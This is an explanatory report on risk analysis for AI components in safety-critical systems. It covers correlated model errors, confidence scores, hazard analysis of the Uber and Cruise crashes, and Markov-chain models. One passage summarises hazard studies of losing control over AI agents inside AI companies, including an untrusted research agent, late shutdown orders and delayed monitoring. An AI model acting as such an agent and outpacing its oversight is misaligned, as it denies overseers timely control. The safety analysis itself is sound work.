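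For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues replace the cells with types of task, such as Python programming or reading comprehension, and weight each by its share of use. Results on one type of task also inform the estimates for related types, which helps where data are scarce. They had no records of real use, so they took the weights from the sizes of the benchmark datasets, a method they say isn't suitable for a real deployment. Their model treats tasks as independent, with a new session for each, so it doesn't cover AI agents that carry information from one task to the next.

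### Three misses in a row

The slow, empty vehicle fails to stop in time only if the detector misses the person in all three frames. An analyst who knows only the 11% average, and assumes that frames are independent, calculates

0.11³ ≈ 0.13%

But the light stays the same throughout an encounter. The correct calculation takes the three misses separately for each kind of light and only then averages:

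0.98 × 0.1³ + 0.02 × 0.6³ = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.216 ≈ 0.53%

In 100,000 encounters, the vehicle would fail to stop in time about 530 times, not 133. The table shows how the gap opens up.

| Successive misses | Pooled light | Separate light | Share that happen in low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.53% | 82% |

The two methods agree for a single frame, so a test that scores frames one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each miss is evidence that the sun is low, so after two misses the chance of a third is 31%, almost three times the average miss rate.

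The low-sun encounters account for most of the risk of three misses, although they are only 2% of the total. Halving the detector's miss rate in ordinary light, from 10% to 5%, would roughly halve the single-frame miss rate but reduce the risk of three misses only from 0.53% to 0.44%. Halving the miss rate in low sun instead would reduce that risk to 0.15%.

### Why separately built versions fail together

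Engineers have long tried to protect systems against software errors with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently, which for a while seemed reasonable to expect from teams that never spoke to each other.

*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, traces the statistical analysis of the problem to a model by Eckhardt and Lee from 1985. In their model, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, which makes it a measure of how difficult x is. Two teams that work separately produce versions that fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this becomes

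P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how much it differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative. Joint failures are therefore at least as common as independence would suggest, and they are exactly as common only if every input is equally hard. The teams don't need to copy from each other or even make the same mistake for this to happen.

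Suppose two teams build detectors for the vehicle, each with the miss rates we have used so far. In a single frame, both miss the person with probability 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.017. If their misses were independent, the probability would be 0.11² = 0.0121. The difference of 0.0049 is the variance of the miss rate across conditions. Low sun is a common cause of misses by both detectors, just as it is for successive frames from one detector.

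Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one version and easy for the other:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both versions and negative if each does well where the other does badly. For example, if the second detector uses a thermal camera, it might miss 11.2% of people in ordinary light but only 1% in low sun. Its average is still 11%, but both detectors miss the same person in 1.11% of frames, slightly less often than independent detectors would. Having a different team build the second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different inputs hard for the two detectors.

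### Whether AI models fail on the same inputs

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently dates from 1986, when Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch decision program from the same specification. The versions failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 candidates. Of these, 48 passed an initial screening and were run on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected under independence. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

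Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single version failed on 387 of the million test inputs and a group of three failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups had no failures. However, if the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. An engineer who assumed independence and calculated the group's failure rate from the single-version average would have greatly underestimated it.

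Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share F₁ × F₂ / T failures by chance, but the programs shared far more. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. Versions from a single model achieved less than 30% of that improvement. The chance formula treats all tests as equally hard, so unequal difficulty alone would produce some of the excess, as Eckhardt and Lee would predict. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this effect by analysing typical and edge-case tests separately. The cause of the excess hardly matters for a risk calculation, because the programs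 fail together either way.

In both experiments the models wrote conventional programs, so the results bear only indirectly on AI components that produce outputs while a system runs. More direct evidence comes from models that answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one in three expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using the two most accurate models may therefore provide less diversity than using two mediocre ones.

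One reason for the agreement is that some wrong options are more tempting, as they are for people. The agreement still makes voting less reliable, because identical wrong answers can form a majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors. Weaker models probably contributed too, since each one's vote counted as much as the best model's.

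Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different study and because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, the evidence as a whole is strong enough that an analyst shouldn't multiply two AI models' failure rates without first measuring how often they fail together.

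Nuclear engineers already quantify common-cause failure. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an Idaho National Laboratory report on digital control systems in reactors, groups components by what they share, such as an input, a functional requirement or a design. For AI components, shared training data would be an obvious addition, but it is harder to check because suppliers often don't publish what they trained a model on.

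### Variation and lack of knowledge

All these calculations treat the miss rates as known. On a real site, the 60% would be an estimate from the few recorded low-sun encounters. The light varies between encounters however much anyone learns about it, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about the 60% is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it.

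Suppose the true miss rate in low sun is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. The chance of three misses is then either 0.23% or 1.12%. These average to 0.67%, but no site will experience that average. If a company runs a hundred vehicles with this detector, they will all have the lower risk or all have the higher one. Because the whole fleet shares this epistemic uncertainty, it doesn't average out over many encounters, so a decision-maker needs to see both figures.

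Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represent this kind of uncertainty with a range of starting assumptions instead of a single one. In their example, a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses. A Bayesian estimate combines the tosses with a prior, a distribution that expresses what was believed beforehand. One reasonable prior gives an estimate of 0.36 for the probability of heads. A set of priors, some favouring heads and some tails, gives estimates from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match its own formula. The range shrinks as data accumulate.

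### Confidence scores

Many AI components attach a score to each output, such as 0.9 for "person." The same learned weights produce both the output and the score, so whatever causes a component to misclassify an image can also make its score wrong. A score of 0.9 therefore does not necessarily mean a 10% chance of error. If a language model writes that it is 95% sure, it generates that percentage in the same way as the rest of its text.

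Developers can check a component's scores against results. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. However, calibration is an average over a particular set of inputs. Suppose our detector reported an 11% chance of a miss for every frame with a person in it. Its scores could be perfectly calibrated over the whole site, yet the real chance of a miss in low sun would be 60%. Multiplying the scores for three frames would also give a 0.13% chance of missing the person in all three, the same mistake as pooling frames from different lighting conditions.

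Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that methods for quantifying uncertainty about individual inputs don't capture uncertainty about reliability in operation. A good uncertainty score for an input can still help the vehicle decide when to slow down. An engineer would have to check the score separately in low sun before using it as a probability in a risk calculation, and low sun is where the site has the fewest encounters to test it on.

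## Tracing AI errors through the control structure by hazard analysis

The slow, empty site vehicle fails to stop in time in 0.53% of encounters, although its detector misses a person in 11% of frames. The failure rate is low because a rule in the control flow makes the vehicle brake at the first detection, so one or two missed frames do no harm.

Suppose the vehicle keeps stopping for shadows, and the supplier changes the rule so that it brakes only after two detections in a row. It must now detect the person in the second frame and in at least one of the other two. If m is the chance of a miss in each frame, then

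P(stops in time) = (1 − m) × (1 − m²)

This gives 89.1% in ordinary light and 25.6% in low sun. The vehicle now fails to stop in time in 12.2% of all encounters, 23 times as often as before, although the detector is the same. The new rule also reduces false alarms. If shadows cause false detections independently in 1% of frames, two in a row occur in only one pair of frames in 10,000.

### What happens to an error on the way

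A vehicle that brakes at the first detection can tolerate most missed detections. Waiting for confirmation delays braking even when the detection is correct, and braking late can be as bad as not braking. Control flow can also turn one kind of error into another. For example, if a vehicle's software labels a pedestrian as a parked car, the next step may predict that she will stay where she is. The braking controller then receives only the wrong prediction of movement, without the label that caused it.

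In a closed loop, a system's actions change the inputs it receives next, so a small error can return to the component that made it and grow. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an example from the 1970s and 1980s called bursting, which affected adaptive controllers. These controllers adjust their own settings by estimating how the plant responds. During a long quiet period, the signals from the plant vary too little for a good estimate, so the settings drift and eventually the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes the signals vary enough for the estimates to improve, and the plant settles down again, so an inspection the next morning may find nothing wrong.

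### Coupling and delay

Two properties of a system help an analyst predict which of these things will happen. The first is coupling, which is how strongly the parts depend on each other and how little slack there is between them. It affects how far an error can spread. The second is the time between the AI component's output and its effect, which determines whether anyone can step in.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions. Williams and Yampolskiy apply his idea to AI with a grid that rates accident risk from low to catastrophic. Dams are tightly coupled but simple, universities are complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. The analyst repeats the rating for each thing the AI component affects, which in a chemical plant could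 be a valve, the flow through it, or a reaction further downstream.

These ratings depend on the analyst's imagination. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free the person.

Delay is easier to measure, but it helps only under certain conditions. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, operators can intervene in time only if they can also observe the relevant state of the system, are paying attention, and can correct the problem once they find it. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a system with a fairly long delay. When a ship takes on liquid hydrogen as fuel, an AI component predicts whether leaked gas will exceed the lower flammability limit (the lowest concentration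 at which it can burn) in 200 seconds, which gives operators about three minutes to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. By contrast, our site vehicle covers the 8 metres from its first camera frame to the person in under three seconds.

AI components can change how tightly a system is coupled. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) studies proposals for AI in microgrids, small electricity networks that can run disconnected from the main grid. A microgrid has little built-in stability, so supply has to follow demand closely. A good demand forecast loosens the coupling by giving controllers time to prepare. An AI component that finds and isolates a faulty line also loosens it by stopping the fault from spreading.

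Response time limits what AI components can do. Local controllers in a microgrid must react in less than a second, while the central controller works on a scale of up to an hour. A detailed AI fault detector may recognise more kinds of fault but take longer to respond, which is dangerous when the system has so little time to react. Gazos and colleagues therefore discuss combining a central AI controller with simpler, faster local devices. This adds parts and interactions between them.

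Gazos and colleagues also point out that microgrid researchers had proposed AI for forecasting, fault detection and energy management separately, without examining what happens when one microgrid uses all three. The energy manager relies on the forecast and the fault detector, and both of those rely on the energy manager. If one of them becomes unreliable, perhaps because somebody has added solar panels without retraining it, the error could cascade through the others. This cascade is plausible, but it is not drawn from an observed accident. Their analysis uses papers published up to July 2022, when most of these systems existed only in simulations and experiments.

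### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel, but the automated driving system was in control. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but did not slow down for her.

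The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the detections became useless. The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other," meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as driving along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as standing still.

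| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
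| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded the earlier ones each time it changed her label, even when the new label was less wrong. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. A test that counted wrong labels would have found the misclassifications but not the loss of her earlier positions.

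The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, avoiding her would have required harder braking or steering than the design allowed. The system then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

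The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of how much each delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Police estimated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in a little over 20 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. But Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g and also limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph even if it had braked without the pause. Steady braking at about 2.6 m/s², little more than a third of Uber's limit, would have stopped the car if it had started four seconds before impact, but the changing classifications delayed braking until gentle braking was no longer enough.

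Other parts of the system could have compensated for the error. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash if she had been paying attention. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars might interfere and because the brake module was not designed to choose between conflicting commands. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

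The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an analyst looking for a broken part would not have found one. Past accidents also gave little warning. Uber's automated cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016, but the Uber car had struck something in only two of them, once a bent bollard and once a parked car.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the tracking fix contributed.

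### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath, then started moving again. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise told the US road safety regulator that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. California's motor vehicle department reported that the taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.

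Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another one. Here, the Cruise system described the first impact wrongly, so pulling over became a second source of injury. The Uber system had failed to brake when it should have, whereas the Cruise system carried out a manoeuvre it should not have. A moving car also has to respond to a pedestrian within seconds, but a car that has already stopped can usually stay put while a person checks what is under it. The pull-over was tightly coupled to the collision report because of a design choice.

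### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such paths before an accident. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who treats safety as a problem of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises the underlying idea that a system is safe while its controllers keep it within certain bounds, called safety constraints. An accident can therefore happen even if every part works as its designers intended.

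The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for a system want to prevent. For the site vehicle, these could be injury to a person, damage to goods, and late deliveries. The analyst then lists the hazards that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One hazard is that the vehicle is moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance. Reversing this gives the safety constraint that the vehicle must be able to stop before reaching anyone in its path.

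Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The braking controller sends commands to the brakes and receives feedback from a speed sensor and, through the AI detector, from the camera. The site manager is above the controller, sets the speed limit and working hours, and receives reports of near misses. Every controller needs a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. The braking controller's process model might contain the vehicle's speed and whether the path ahead is clear, but not the weight of the load.

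The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities: the controller doesn't issue the command, issues it when it causes a hazard, issues it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why the unsafe command might occur. The table applies this to the command "brake."

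| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Possible loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not issued | The vehicle keeps going towards a person | Low sun hides the person in all three frames, so the process model still shows a clear path |
| Issued when it causes a hazard | The vehicle brakes hard with an unstable load, and boxes fall on a bystander | The detector reports the figure on a safety poster as a person |
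| Issued too late | The loaded vehicle first brakes 4 metres from a person | The detector misses two frames, and the controller assumes the stopping distance of an empty vehicle |
| Stopped too soon | The vehicle releases the brakes while a person is still ahead | The detector finds the person in one frame and misses him in the next, so the controller treats the path as clear |

The "stopped too soon" row shows that the 0.53% calculated earlier holds only if the vehicle, once it has detected someone, brakes to a stop and stays there. If the controller acts on the latest frame alone, the outcome depends on the third frame, and the chance of failing to stop in time rises to 11%. Like Uber's software, this controller would discard its earlier information about the person. The remedy is a written, testable requirement that, after any detection, the vehicle keeps braking to a standstill and doesn't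 move off until a separate check shows that the path is clear.

The same questions apply to people. If the manager extends working hours into the evening, the command "set working hours" can become unsafe because the vehicle will drive in low sun more often. The manager may not realise this if the near-miss reports don't record the lighting conditions.

### Applications of STPA to AI

Most STPA studies of AI in these two years deal with language models inside AI companies rather than vehicles or power plants. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes in each part of a control loop: the controller's rules, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors and actuators, and the delays between them. They demonstrated the prompts on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. They considered only a simple loop and left systems with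 several AI agents, or with both human and AI controllers, for later work.

Mylius applied every stage of STPA to a published scenario in which a company uses an untrusted AI agent for research. He found several ways each command could be unsafe, such as staff ordering a shutdown too late. He concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured workshops may miss. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found software defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, although it is easier to see which defects mattered after the incidents have happened.

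*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used STPA and two related methods to study an AI agent that writes code inside a generic AI company. One of these, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, looks for missing controllers and feedback in early descriptions of a system, and it produced about 50 items from published safety documents. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it, though the paper acknowledges that such a person may exist in practice. The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work combine. It suggested that safeguards could gradually become less independent and less well adjusted without any single failure.

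STPA added the problem of delay, since a correct command to intervene is useless if it arrives after the damage. The published material described monitoring with a delay of 30 minutes, which may be too long for an agent that can make many changes in that time.

The three methods found different things, which is a reason to combine them but not evidence that they work better than older methods. Carlucci and colleagues excluded fault trees, event trees, FMEA, HAZOP and bow-tie diagrams (explained in a later section) because of how those methods work, without trying them on the same case. A fair comparison would give the same system to several teams per method and check which real failure paths each team found. Each method would need more than one team because Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and reach different lists of hazards. The studies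 also aren't fully independent, since Sean Fillingham is an author of two of them, and Barrett and colleagues thank Mylius for his advice.

### Guidewords and triggering conditions

HAZOP, the guideword study, identifies many of the same errors as the STPA table. The guideword "none" leads a team to the missed person, and "late" leads it to the detection at 4 metres. Carlucci and colleagues object that HAZOP assumes well-defined points in a process, each with a clear design intent. This is a serious problem for an agent that can edit almost anything in a company's software, but less serious for the site vehicle, where everyone agrees that the signal to the brakes should arrive before the vehicle runs out of room to stop.

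STPA has the advantage of making the analyst examine the controller's process model and the people above the controller. A HAZOP team studying the Uber car might have asked what would happen if the classification were wrong. To find the actual problem, it would also have needed to ask what the software did with an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. STPA leads to that question more directly, because the analyst has to explain how the controller's model of the road could become wrong. Even so, an analyst who didn't know that the software discarded those positions could have completed the analysis without finding the problem.

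ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, starts from the circumstances in which a system performs badly. It deals with harm that occurs without a fault, when the intended function isn't good enough for the situation. A triggering condition is a feature of the situation that exposes a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness in the specification or in the system's performance. The result is hazardous behaviour, which causes harm if someone is in the way and can't avoid it. For the site vehicle, the chain is:

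low sun → detector performs poorly in glare → vehicle doesn't brake → collision

In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The insufficiencies were that the design did not account for such pedestrians and that a rule erased an object's earlier positions.

The standard also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and calls for reducing the risk from both. STPA can help with the unknown ones by suggesting new chains. STPA assumes the worst surrounding conditions, so the analysis is the same whether low sun occurs in 2% of encounters or 20%. But engineers can look for the standard's triggering conditions on real roads and count them, which makes it easier to estimate how often the chain occurs.

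### Paths without probabilities

An STPA table doesn't rank its rows by importance. The missed person in low sun and the boxes falling because of a safety poster each get one row, although one may be a thousand times more likely than the other. A site manager with money for either a better camera or a safer way to secure loads, but not both, can't choose between them from the table alone. Flehmig and colleagues note that, in the literature they reviewed, advocates of STPA for AI use it to identify risks but offer no formula for evaluating them.

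Advocates reply that numerical estimates are of little use without data to support them. Carlucci and colleagues argue that for loss of control over AI systems, analysts have no accepted way to divide the paths into measurable steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature tests of a model's tendency to cause one. A list of paths is still useful, because engineers can block a path without knowing its probability. Mylius adds that the scenarios STPA finds can be better inputs to a later risk assessment. This reply is good for unprecedented events but weaker for the site vehicle, since its owner can record the light and count the misses. There, it makes sense to use STPA to find the paths and then estimate how often each occurs, which requires the numerical models in the next section.

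Flehmig and colleagues propose a shortcut to account for human and organisational factors that a calculation may leave out. They use a standard definition of risk as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence, and multiply the risk by a "socio-technical alignment" factor between 0 and 2. A value below 1 means the technology, operators and organisation fit together well enough to reduce the risk, and a value above 1 means they increase it.

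Flehmig and colleagues illustrate the factor with the hydrogen system. In one version of the design, an AI component warns the operators of a dangerous gas concentration. Another version adds a monitor for the AI component and a check on its input data. With these additions, the AI component should miss fewer leaks, so a conventional analysis would count them as an improvement. They point out that the additions could also make things worse, for example if operators don't understand the new alarms or receive conflicting advice from the monitor and the AI component.

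The concern is sound, but the factor doesn't yet measure it. The paper gives no tested way to calculate the factor's value and states that its case study isn't a formal validation. The upper limit of 2 implies that bad training and a poor safety culture can at most double the risk, which seems too low for a system that depends on an operator noticing an alarm. A single factor also doesn't show which step of the accident has become more likely.

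An ordinary event tree can represent the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI component predicts 90% of dangerous leaks and operators respond successfully to 90% of its warnings, so they deal with 81% of leaks. If the automatic shutdown fails in 1% of the remaining cases, the chance of an accident per dangerous leak is 0.19%. Now suppose the additions raise the share of predicted leaks to 95%, but extra alarms reduce the operators' success rate to 80%. Operators then deal with only 76% of leaks, and the chance of an accident rises to 0.24%. Finding out whether this would happen on a real ship would require measuring how operators respond with and without the extra alarms.

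## Computing outcomes with state models of the AI component and its system

An event tree suits the hydrogen leak because the accident has only a few steps and each happens once. A steering system makes a new decision every moment, and each decision changes what the camera records next. With three possible actions per step, a tree of 40 steps has 3⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹) branches. Most of the differences between these branches don't affect what happens next. A vehicle 4 metres from a person, at a given speed and in a given light, has the same chance of hitting them however it got there. Analysts can therefore merge the branches into a manageable number of situations, called states, and work out the probability of moving from one state to another.

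Brakes and steering are fairly easy to describe this way because they follow known rules. The camera and the AI component are harder because nobody has an equation for how low sun affects a large neural network's output. This section's main method replaces both with a table that gives the probability of each output for each true state.

### From test results to a Markov chain

The table comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often a component gave each output for each true answer. Suppose that testers run the site vehicle's detector on 2,000 frames taken in low sun, half of them with a person ahead:

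| True state | Output "person" | Output "nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | 400 | 600 |
| Nobody ahead | 10 | 990 |

Dividing each count C by the total of its row gives α(s, y), the probability of output y when the true state is s:

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′)

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. The chance of missing a person is 600/1,000 = 0.6, the low-sun rate we have used so far.

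The controller turns the output y into a command g(y), and the vehicle's physics determine the next state, f(s, g(y)). The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then the total probability of all the outputs that take the vehicle there:

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over the outputs y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a set of states in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Earlier events matter only if the current state records them. This restriction keeps the calculation small but also causes the method's most serious errors.

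### The vehicle's outcomes

The loaded vehicle travels at 3 m/s and needs 4.5 metres to stop. Its chain has six states. In three of them, the vehicle is still approaching, with the person 8, 6 or 4 metres ahead. In the other three, it has stopped in time, hit the person at 1 m/s, or hit the person at the full 3 m/s. A detection at 8 or 6 metres leads to a stop in time. At 4 metres, a detection leads to the 1 m/s impact and a miss leads to the 3 m/s impact.

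Let h(s) be the probability of eventually reaching the full-speed impact from state s. It is 1 in that state itself and 0 in the other two endings. For the remaining states,

h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × h(s′)

If the miss rate per frame is m, h is m at 4 metres, m² at 6 metres and m³ at 8 metres. The same procedure gives the other two outcomes.

| Outcome | Ordinary light | Low sun | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
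| Stops in time | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.983 |
| Impact at 1 m/s | 0.009 | 0.144 | 0.0117 |
| Impact at 3 m/s | 0.001 | 0.216 | 0.0053 |

If the person doesn't step aside, the vehicle hits him in 1.7% of encounters. Low sun accounts for about a quarter of the slow impacts but 82% of the full-speed ones, so it makes collisions more severe on average as well as more frequent.

A six-state chain is easy to solve by hand. For larger chains, engineers use probabilistic model checking, in which a program such as PRISM or Storm takes the chain and a precise question ("What is the probability of ever reaching a full-speed impact?") and solves the equations. Unlike a simulation, which samples some of the paths, a model checker accounts for all of them, including paths too rare to appear in a million simulated runs. The accuracy of its answer still depends on how well the chain represents the system.

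### A car and a pedestrian

An early version of the method shows that whether an error matters can depend on when it occurs. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models a car on a road divided into 65 cells. On the pavement beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise.

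The example uses a made-up confusion matrix. When a pedestrian is present, the component reports "pedestrian" 10 times out of 15, "object" twice and "empty" three times. The controller treats the latest report as correct. It slows the car to a crawl for an object and speeds up if the pavement seems empty, and it can change the car's speed by only one cell per step at a time.

A car that starts at ten cells per step has just enough road to stop, provided it slows down at every step. During the first nine steps, mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm, because the car slows down for objects too. A single report of "empty" makes it overshoot. At the last step, only the correct report will do. The chance of stopping in the right place is therefore

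(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

The paper prints 0.895, ten times what its own formula gives.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between recall and precision, two common measures of accuracy. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the component recognises, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are correct. Developers of safety systems usually favour recall. In the model, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for a lamp post or an empty pavement, which violated the other requirement. A developer could not choose the best setting from either measure alone, because the choice depends on the car's speed and on how bad each mistake is.

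### An aircraft on a taxiway

The best-documented application uses TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its nose points away from it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three. They then compared the network's estimates with the true positions for 11,108 images from Boeing. It put 62% of them in the right distance band and 70% in the right heading band. This is its table for heading:

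| True heading | Reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The system is in a harmful state when it is more than 8 metres from the centre line or pointing more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues published the complete chain, including the controller's rules, so anyone can trace an error through it by hand.

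Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The network's most common heading error is to report that it points left, and the controller responds by steering right. Counting every combination of reports that has this effect, the aircraft ends up right of the line and pointing right with a probability of 27%. In that state, the network may again report that it points left. If it also places the aircraft on the centre line, the controller steers right a second time and the heading passes 35 degrees. The chance of a second right turn is 3.7%, so

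0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

In the model, an aircraft that starts perfectly has about a 1% chance of exceeding the heading limit within two steering decisions. Exceeding it takes two errors in the same direction, and the first error puts the aircraft in a state where the network is less accurate. The overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show this variation between states.

The model is coarse. A single decision turns the aircraft by a whole heading band, and the chain treats errors in distance and heading as independent to keep the tables small. The 1% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a real aircraft, but the calculation is useful for finding which errors lead to trouble and comparing designs.

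Păsăreanu and colleagues compared two designs. In the second, the system checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with large errors. If it finds one, it discards the image and takes another, up to a limit. The check rejected 18% of the images, and heading accuracy on the rest rose to 76%. Repeating the two-step calculation with the new tables gives 0.4% instead of 1%. However, the chain gives every new image the same 82% chance of passing. If glare caused the first rejection, an image taken a moment later will probably fail too, so the aircraft may have to stop far more often than the model predicts.

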